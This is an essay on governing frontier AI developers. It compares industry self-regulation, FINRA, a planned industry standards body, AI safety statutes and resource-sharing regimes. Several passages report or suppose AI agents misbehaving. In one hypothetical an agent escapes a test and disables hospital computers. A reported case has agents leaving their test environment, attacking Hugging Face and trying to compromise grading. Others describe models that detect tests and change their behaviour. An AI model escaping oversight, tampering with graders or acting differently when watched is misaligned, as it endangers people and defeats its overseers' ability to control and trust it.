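In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger used statistical methods to separate the effect of the code from the kind of company that joins, with data on more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants owned by members released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members. The estimate depends on how well their method removes the differences between the groups, and companies report their own releases to the inventory. Still, two studies with different methods found no sign that the code reduced pollution.

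The code may have worked better against accidents. In a companion study, the same two economists estimated that membership cut the number of accidents at a plant by about two thirds, possibly because everybody hears about an explosion and it damages the whole industry, while a slow rise in emissions attracts little attention. If the same applies to AI, a code without sanctions might do more to prevent public incidents than to expose hidden flaws.

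The association later replaced self-assessment with outside certification. By the end of 2005, members had to have independent auditors examine their head offices and a sample of their plants. This made it harder for a company to claim practices it did not have. But the auditors mainly check whether a company has a management system and follows it, and a plant can pass that check while still polluting heavily. Neither pollution study covers the years after the change, so they cannot show whether certification helped.

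### The nuclear operators' institute

In December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, American nuclear power companies founded a much stricter body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Every company operating a commercial reactor joined. About every two years, a team from the institute, including experienced staff from other companies, spends roughly two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, asks managers about problems and rates the plant.

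The institute keeps its reports from the public, which makes employees more willing to talk about mistakes. It shares its ratings with the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting, so a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion they may value most. The mutual insurer that covers the plants requires membership in the institute and considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poor rating also costs money.

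The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government regulator that can shut a reactor down, can see the institute's findings but normally does not release them. In 1992, after a public interest group requested such reports, a federal appeals court allowed the commission to keep them secret because the institute had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. Residents near a plant therefore can't read its most candid safety review.

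Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, showed the limits of private pressure. The institute had criticised the plant for years and warned executives at its owner, Philadelphia Electric, with little effect. In March 1987, the Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the company's board that the recovery plan was inadequate and that senior management was at fault. The chairman and the president both left in 1988, and the plant restarted the following year.

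The institute knew for years that the Peach Bottom plant was dangerous but neither fixed it nor told the public. After the regulator closed the plant, the institute pushed for changes at the top of the company, a level that an inspector checking equipment and procedures might not have reached. The case suggests that private reviewers can find deep problems but need someone else to make the company act on them.

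The political scientist Joseph Rees explained the institute's influence in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, each operator believed that one more serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country, so a careless company was a threat to the careful ones. Rees also gave the Commission much of the credit, since executives took the institute's warnings more seriously when they knew that the government might act next.

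Safety at American plants improved considerably during the institute's first decade, but the Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time, so it is hard to separate the institute's effect from the Commission's. Most operators sold electricity in their own regions and did not compete for customers, so they lost almost nothing by telling another company how to avoid a mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic may fear the same disaster, but they lack this advantage because they compete for customers.

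### The brokers' regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American securities brokers. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes how FINRA and its predecessors wrote rules, inspected firms and expelled members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The law requires nearly all brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA. An expelled firm therefore can't simply keep doing business with the public as a non-member, which gives FINRA a sanction that the chemical association never had.

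A body with such a power needs oversight. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and reviews its penalties. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage through a fast procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably can't make the final decision on whether a company stays in business. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions a broader objection, which the Examiner had published a year earlier, that such bodies are opaque and use powers that belong to government.

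A body with strong powers may choose not to use them. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that FINRA did not apply its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers to any firm in the label's first year. The consulting firm SLCG, which works for securities lawyers, counted at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were too low and that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

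For example, if compliance costs a firm $10 million a year and FINRA fines it $5 million every second year, breaking the rules saves the firm $7.5 million a year. Expulsion would change this calculation, but a regulator may hesitate to expel a very large firm because that would also hurt its customers. An AI body would face the same difficulty with a developer whose models run in hospitals and banks.

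FINRA also depends on money from the firms it regulates. It limits these firms' influence by giving public representatives more board seats than industry representatives. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that public representatives can develop their own conflicts of interest. It recommends that AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment, and that whoever defines "safe" take no industry money.

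### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In 2026, FINRA became the favourite model for regulating AI in the United States. Thomas (2026) proposed an AI version in April and recounts that Google adopted the structure in June. In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a federally supervised body that would review the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States.

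Not every developer wanted this design. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block a release from the first day. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher outside the industry, said much the same in Kahn's newsletter, accepting a voluntary start only with a clear plan for making the rules mandatory.

The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the effort stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The administration then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before it would get involved. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They have tentatively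 named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| | FINRA | The planned Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers dealing with the public | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Government oversight | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | None |
| Inspections | Its own examiners | Outside testers; its own role is in dispute |

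Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest list of the Authority's intended work. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and define how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. Some members of the working group want the Authority to run its own tests because they think the government's testing centre, CAISI, has too few resources.

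A common definition of a reportable incident would make it harder for each company to decide for itself what counts. Auditors with a shared qualification could produce results that outsiders can compare. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out the Authority's enforcement powers. An incident guideline without a penalty would leave a company in C's position free not to report incidents.

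The Authority had apparently not launched by early December 2026. In September, the three companies hoped to start it by the end of the year or early in 2027, and they had not yet approached some of their candidates to lead it. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed a body modelled on FINRA among the ideas that policymakers and commentators had floated. The Authority is separate from the White House Accord, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed five days after news of the plan appeared.

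As reported, the plan resembles FINRA less than the comparison suggests. According to an article in Lawfare, the Frontier Model Forum lacks the legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that a supervised self-regulator has. The planned Authority also lacks all three. Unless its founders add outside audits and real sanctions, it may most closely resemble the chemical association before 2005.

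The founders could add both without waiting for Congress. Members could sign a contract that lets the Authority inspect their logs, collect penalties from a deposit and publicly name any company it expels. Insurers could charge developers with poor results more, as the nuclear insurer does. Large customers could each decide to buy only certified models, although antitrust law would restrict any agreement among developers to shut out an uncertified rival. The Authority would still have no power over a developer that refused to join, and no regulator would back the Authority as the Commission did at Peach Bottom.

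### Whether it would shut out smaller developers

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, made the sharpest criticism of industry-made rules. On 13 September, in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accused the largest American developers of forming a cartel. He compared their plans to the credit-rating system that the SEC created in 1975, when it gave official status to three firms without publishing how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later, still only three firms had that status. Bond issuers paid the firms that rated their bonds, and those firms gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

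Rules can also favour large companies without excluding anyone by name. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, making this objection to Amodei's separate plan for legislation. He called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If meeting a standard costs $30 million a year, a developer with $30 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it, while a challenger with $300 million spends 10 percent.

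Hassabis's July proposal partly addresses this concern. It exempts every model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities, and any organisation can reach frontier status by meeting published benchmarks. Open-source developers would have seats on the board. The current plan seems to keep some of this approach, since 李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers would probably not face assessment in the first round.

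The exemption helps a small company only until it catches up, when it would have to meet standards that its largest competitors wrote, judged by benchmarks they helped choose. A company that stays out of the first round may also have no say in the first rules. Some people in the industry told The Information that they worried about this, particularly for open-model developers. The exemption also creates a safety risk, because a less capable model that anyone can download and modify may still be dangerous.

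Gomez runs a competitor of the three founders, so he has a commercial interest in weaker rules for his own company. But his historical example shows a real design fault, which the founders can partly avoid by publishing the criteria for members and auditors, giving independent directors a majority and charging fees in proportion to revenue. They can't remove the conflict of interest as long as developers choose and pay their own auditors, because an auditor that failed OpenAI's model might not get Anthropic's business either.

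Governments may settle some of these questions first. California recently passed laws that create a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The registry's standards for auditors' independence overlap with the qualifications the Authority wants to set. If the two sets of standards differ, a developer could belong to the Authority, pass its audit and still need a different auditor in California.

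## Duties set by statute

A developer can decline to sign a contract or join an industry body, but it can't opt out of a statute in a market where it does business. By December 2026, two laws were in force for frontier developers: the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is before Congress.

| Law | Status | Deadline for incident reports | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
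|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; in emergencies, an authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
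| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Commerce Department; in emergencies, law enforcement | $1 million per violation per day |

### The EU's powers and the Code

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

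Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information from a developer. If this information doesn't show whether the developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the model's API or other technical means, including source code. Britain's AISI has no such right, so Anthropic could leave it out of testing in September. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, a problem that even full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve.

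The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. Before imposing a fine, it must also show the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Four months of fining power is therefore too short to judge enforcement.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice turns the Act's general duties into specific commitments. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each model's risks, normally by the time they release it. They also have independent evaluators assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search. Signatories may use the second exception often because evaluators are scarce. After release, they must give some outside researchers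 free access to the model, including a version with fewer safeguards.

By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, Meta refused to sign, and no large Chinese developer was among the signatories. The Code's introductory text describes sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure as advantageous, but it doesn't commit signatories to share either with one another.

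### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, and sooner if someone faces an imminent risk of death or injury. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says this summary is due every three months. Without these summaries, the state might know nothing about a model that a company uses only in its own research.

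The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

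The law also lets California's attorney general seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. The developer may still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. The protection doesn't cover employees who tell another developer that its model may have the same problem.

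The law's only provision for sharing a scarce resource is CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) describes a consortium that is to develop a framework for the cluster, which could help researchers who can't afford to run large tests. But developers don't have to contribute their own computing power, and the project depends on money from the Legislature.

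In September 2026, California enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains that anyone who audits compliance with the state's AI laws must register from 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors who want a stronger credential can apply to become independent verification organisations. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

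New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first report can be brief, covering the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines.

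Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audit requirement starts a year later. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that large developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

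### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not it injures anyone. Unauthorised access to model weights also counts by itself. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

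The bill would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks. A developer counts as large if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. The organisation would report to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

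A verifier could see unredacted records and question staff. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. These powers go well beyond those of the evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI. But the developer would choose its own verifier, which would create the same conflict of interest as in the planned Standards Authority.

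The bill is unlikely to become law in its original form. One clause would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. In November, Trahan released an outline of changes that would let stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported at the end of the month that the full text was not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

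### One incident, two regulators

Suppose a San Francisco developer with annual revenue of €20 billion has signed the EU Code. On 1 December 2026, its staff discover that an agent has escaped from an internal test and disabled computers at a hospital in Belgium. One patient is already injured, and others are in danger. The staff stop the agent the next day. On 4 December, they learn that the patient has died, and on 20 January they finish the repairs.

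| Deadline | Recipient | What the developer must report | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | An authority able to respond, such as the police | People are in imminent danger | Depends on the authority |
| 6 December | EU AI Office | The cyberattack | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| 14 December | EU AI Office | The death | As above |
| 16 December | California's Office of Emergency Services | The incident, its date and the link to internal use | Exempt from the state's public records law |
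| 3 January | EU AI Office | Progress since the first report | As for other EU reports |
| 21 March | EU AI Office | Final report | As for other EU reports |

The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. It requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident ends. If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital, the first EU deadline would have been 3 December. In California, officials may pass the report to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. If the incident had happened in January, New York's 72-hour rule could have required another report to a different office.

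Suppose a second developer uses the same test software and so has the same security hole. None of the deadlines requires anyone to warn it. California will publish anonymous, combined information about incidents once a year, starting in January 2027. If the hospital case comes too late for the first report, the second developer may not read about it until 2028, and even then may not learn which software to repair.

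The penalties also differ. In the contract among four developers, an incident report usually cost its sender $2 million in exposure and staff time. California's maximum fine for one missed report is $1 million, so a developer would save money by not reporting even if it were certain to be caught. The EU could fine this developer up to €600 million. At an exchange rate of about one to one, a 1-in-300 chance of paying the full amount would be enough to offset the cost of reporting. Under the federal bill, a report that arrives 60 days late could cost up to $60 million. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, however, so the real deterrent is probably weaker.

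The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for California's law. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents left their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Without an injury, this would not count as loss of control under SB 53. OpenAI might have had to report the incident as deception, because the agents used an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the grading system. But lawyers could argue about whether this materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The federal bill would have covered the escape much more clearly. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, so the 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen around 22 July, a day after the company told the public.

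### Up to governments, seldom sideways

These laws require developers to share safety information with governments and the public, but rarely with other developers. The table lists the provisions that come closest to requiring sharing between developers.

| Provision | What can reach another developer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of a model's abilities and limits | Only for companies that build the model into their own AI systems |
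| EU Code, introductory text | Evaluation methods and infrastructure | Encouragement only |
| Public frameworks, model reports and audit summaries | Anything the company publishes | Companies may remove secrets and security details |
| Annual incident summaries in California and in the federal bill | Patterns across several incidents | Anonymous, and possibly a year late |
| CalCompute | Computing power | Public resources, not the developers' own |
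| Verifiers in the federal bill | Testing skills learned at one company and used at another | Confidentiality rules |
| Senate amendment 6561 | Possibly threat information | Proposal only |

The Senate amendment in the Congressional Record is the most direct attempt to encourage cooperation. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks proposed adding a section on "collaboration on adversarial threats and AI security risks" to the annual defence bill. The amendment uses the definition of antitrust law in the 2015 cybersecurity act, so it probably gives legal protection to companies that choose to cooperate.

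None of the laws and bills considered here gives a developer the right to see a rival's attack reports. Only Article 53 imposes a real duty to send information from one company to another, and it mainly serves customers. A small change could alter this. California already lists the officials who may receive an incident report, and the Legislature could also let the Office of Emergency Services send a warning, without the reporting company's name or secrets, to every developer that might have the same flaw.

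The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will hold back from sharing if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting requirements. Suppose developer B tells developer A about an attack, and A's staff then find signs that someone has already used it to steal A's model weights. Under the federal bill, A would have 72 hours to report the theft. Without B's warning, A might not have known there was anything to report, and the deadline might never have started.

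The Forum recommends leaving near misses to voluntary channels and keeping mandatory reports for well-defined incidents. Its members have an interest in that arrangement because they would have to file fewer reports. Still, one benefit of SB 53's narrow definition is that developers can discuss most near misses without having to report them. The drawback is that regulators may not hear about a dangerous pattern until someone gets hurt.

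### What a statute adds to a promise

Meta declined to sign the Code but is still bound by the AI Act. The Commission can send more requests for information to a company that doesn't follow the Code, because that company has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

A statute also continues to bind a company after its management changes. This protects the duty to report much better than the content of the company's safety policy. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, but the law didn't require the company to keep that commitment.

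The records these laws create may be more valuable than the fines. Under the federal bill, developers would have to keep the passages they removed from public reports for at least five years. An investigator could then compare what a company knew with what it published. An auditor also needs a second record to detect withholding from the Forum's pool, and a regulator's incident file could provide it.

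Critics object that legislators can't keep up with AI. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replies that the federal bill licenses verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress. This answers the objection well for testing methods but not for the law's coverage, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If better techniques make a model dangerous at a tenth of that computing power, Congress will have to change the law to cover that model.

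Another objection is that companies will do only the minimum the law requires. Annual audits don't prevent this, because a company can write an undemanding framework and follow it. Verifiers could help because they would judge whether the framework is good enough. But under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage could pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, and the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved proved unsafe. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

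The cost to small companies depends on which companies the law covers. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's announcement of the bill, Congressman Scott Franklin says it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models. That is mostly right, although a challenger with $300 million in annual revenue would count as large under the bill once it had spent $1 billion on AI within three years. The same company would not face California's extra duties, which start at $500 million in annual revenue. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses.

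A single federal standard would reduce that cost, but it could also stop states from responding to new risks. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", referring to a proposed three-year limit on state laws. New York's partial solution is to let developers satisfy some of its requirements by following a designated federal standard, as long as they send the state copies of their incident reports. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the provision.

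These laws apply to foreign developers that do business locally. The AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, and a provider based elsewhere must usually appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission can fine such a company or order it to withdraw a model. But it has little power over a developer that releases its weights for free and has no staff, customers or assets in Europe. Even if the developer obeyed an order to withdraw the model, users could keep running the copies they had already downloaded.

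## Dividing too small a supply: groundwater and oil

Frontier AI laws set rules for when developers must report an incident, but not for which developer gets an evaluator's next free week. Water users near Los Angeles and oil-importing governments have both had to divide a resource when one party's use leaves less for the others. The water users agreed to pump less and kept to their limits for decades. The governments wrote a binding formula for sharing oil and then avoided using it, although their duty to store oil proved useful.

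### How Pasadena ended a pumping race

Raymond Basin is a natural underground reservoir beneath Pasadena and its neighbours. Other well owners could pump whatever water one owner left in the ground, so nobody gained by pumping less alone. Between 1922 and 1937, the water level in Pasadena's wells fell by more than 100 feet. The city asked the other users to join it in pumping less. When they refused, it sued Alhambra and the basin's other main users.

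The court asked a state agency to investigate the shortage, which cost the parties about $53,000 (Blomquist 1992, *Dividing the Waters*). The agency estimated the basin's safe yield, the amount it could supply each year without running down, at 21,900 acre-feet. Users were taking about 29,400 acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers an acre one foot deep.)

California law did not make clear who had to cut back. Landowners above the basin had one kind of right, while cities and companies that piped the water elsewhere had another. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) illustrates the risk to each side with an example in which the landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet, the others pump 18,000, and the total has to fall to 22,000. The landowners would be left with 4,000 if a judge put them last, and the others with 10,000 if a judge put the landowners first. Cutting everyone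 by the same percentage would give the two groups 8,800 and 13,200, which both could accept more easily than the risk of a trial. Having one lawyer represent sixteen of the parties also helped.

The parties negotiated an equal percentage cut. Each user started from the highest amount it had pumped continuously over a five-year period before the lawsuit. The agreement cut all these amounts by about 31 percent so that their total matched the safe yield. Every active party except the California-Michigan Land and Water Company eventually signed. In December 1944, the judge approved the terms and imposed them on the company too. It had been pumping more than 800 acre-feet a year and received a right to 359. The company appealed, but the California Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Pasadena v. Alhambra* in 1949.

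The judgment let users exceed their annual right by up to 20 percent if they stayed within the total over five years. They could also sell or lease their rights, and those that expected to need less than their share had to offer the rest to an exchange pool. Pasadena, which could import river water, offered as much as 3,929 acre-feet in one year, and water companies that could not yet import any bought it.

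However, the ruling gave users of other overdrawn basins a reason to pump more. If a court later divided their water by past use, the heaviest pumpers would get the largest shares.

### West Basin's conditional agreement

West Basin, on the coast, was a harder case. The lawsuit there grew to about 500 parties with differing interests. Seawater was ruining wells near the ocean, while many inland users had noticed little effect. In 1952, seven years after three large producers sued, the state agency recommended cutting annual pumping from about 90,000 acre-feet to 30,000. Most large users thought this cut was far too severe.

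The users' association appointed a committee of lawyers and engineers to find a compromise. Ostrom (1965), in *Public Entrepreneurship*, reports that the engineers thought a cut of 25 to 30 percent would cause no serious economic harm. The committee still had to decide which year's figures to base rights on. The larger producers' rights would total 44,387 acre-feet on 1945 figures and 63,728 on 1949 figures. The committee chose 1949, which let almost everyone pump more but also rewarded companies that had increased their pumping during the lawsuit. Industrial users' rights were 60 percent higher than on 1945 figures, while public agencies' rights were 29 percent higher. The California Water Service Company, which had helped start the lawsuit and then held its pumping steady, got a smaller share of the total than it would have on 1945 figures.

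Nobody wanted to cut back while others kept pumping, so the interim agreement had a minimum participation clause based on shares of the water rather than the number of signatures. Ostrom puts the threshold at 80 percent and Blomquist at 70. Holders of 82.5 percent had signed by November 1954, and the judge approved the agreement the following February. Using shares of the water made the threshold easier to reach because 19 producers did about 85 percent of the pumping.

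Two large users stayed out of the agreement. The California Water Service Company kept to its share anyway, but the inland city of Hawthorne increased its pumping. By 1960 Hawthorne was taking over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its share, which saved it at least $100,000 while its neighbours paid for more expensive imported water. Unlike the free riders in the game with six developers, Hawthorne could not stay outside indefinitely, because the final judgment of 1961 applied to it too. The city lost its appeal in 1964.

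Pumping in West Basin fell from 94,070 acre-feet in 1953 to 67,650 in 1956, and to about 46,000 by 1990. Water levels in the southern part of the basin rose by 5 to 15 feet within about a year. Users could bear the cuts largely because they could buy water from the Colorado River. California had also changed its law so that users who switched to imported water would keep their pumping rights.

Even so, the final judgment allowed users to pump nearly twice the safe yield. To make up the difference, they helped create a public district that taxed pumping and bought water to refill the aquifer. A line of wells along the coast injects fresh water to keep seawater out.

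### Meters and published records

In both basins, the court appointed the state water agency as watermaster, a neutral party that checks the meters and publishes how much each user pumps. The agency did not prosecute anyone. An official explained in 1960 that it wanted to "stay as neutral as possible" to encourage voluntary cooperation. Instead, any holder of a water right could take an overpumper to court.

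Publicity was often enough to stop overpumping. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its West Basin share for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to it, and the company soon complied. In Raymond Basin, the parties did not need to impose a single sanction for overpumping in more than 45 years. Monitoring cost about $3 per acre-foot in 1985, when imported water for replenishing the groundwater cost $153.

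Before it had a watermaster, West Basin's association also discouraged false reports by basing each member's fees and votes on the pumping that member reported. A member that understated its pumping paid lower fees but had fewer votes.

From cases around the world in which users had managed a shared resource for a long time, Ostrom drew eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
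2. The rules fit local conditions, and what users contribute matches what they take.
3. Users can help change the rules.
4. Monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase for repeated or serious breaches.
6. Users have a cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The government respects their right to organise.
8. Large systems consist of smaller ones with their own rules.

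*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies and found the principles well supported. It split three of the principles in two, for instance separating the monitoring of users from the monitoring of the resource.

The principles describe arrangements that last, but many groups never create one. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap (2017) found that 309 of California's 445 groundwater basins had no limits on pumping and another 105 had weak plans. Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, attribute West Basin's success to five things that its users could develop: reliable information, a place to talk, a fair way to divide costs, enforceable conditional contracts and effective monitoring. The users relied on courts and a state agency for much of this.

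### The oil formula that governments avoided

In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut production and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands because of their support for Israel. Less than a year earlier, European governments had adopted a plan for sharing oil in an emergency, but they did not activate it. Britain and France feared that openly helping the Dutch would endanger their own supplies. The Dutch replied that they might cut natural gas exports to their neighbours. The Netherlands got its oil because the international oil companies, rather than other governments, quietly rerouted oil from other sources and spread the shortage fairly evenly.

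The following year, sixteen governments agreed to a binding treaty, the International Energy Program, and created the International Energy Agency (IEA) to run it. The treaty (text on the Latvian legal website Likumi.lv) first required each member to hold enough emergency reserves to last 60 days without net oil imports. Members later raised this to 90 days. A country could count stored oil, its ability to switch fuels, and its ability to start extra production toward the requirement.

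The treaty also set out how to share a shortage. If the group lost at least 7 percent of its supply, every member had to reduce consumption by 7 percent, and a formula determined who owed oil to whom. A member that lost more than 7 percent of its own supply could also ask for help. Once the agency found that either condition had been met, sharing would begin unless a large majority voted against it, so no single government could block it.

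In a simplified case, countries X and Y each use 100 units of oil. X imports all of it, while Y imports 50 and produces 50. A crisis reduces their combined supply from 200 to 180, and X bears the whole loss.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Supply during the crisis | 80 | 100 |
| Permitted use after a 7% cut | 93 | 93 |
| Taken from own reserves | 4 | 2 |
| Share of supply under the formula | 89 | 91 |
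| Transfer | Receives 9 | Gives 9 |

The two countries are allowed to use 186 units but have only 180, so 6 must come from storage. X supplies twice as much of the stored oil as Y because it imports twice as much and so has to hold twice the reserves. Y has lost no oil, but it must ask its citizens to use 7 percent less and must send 9 units abroad.

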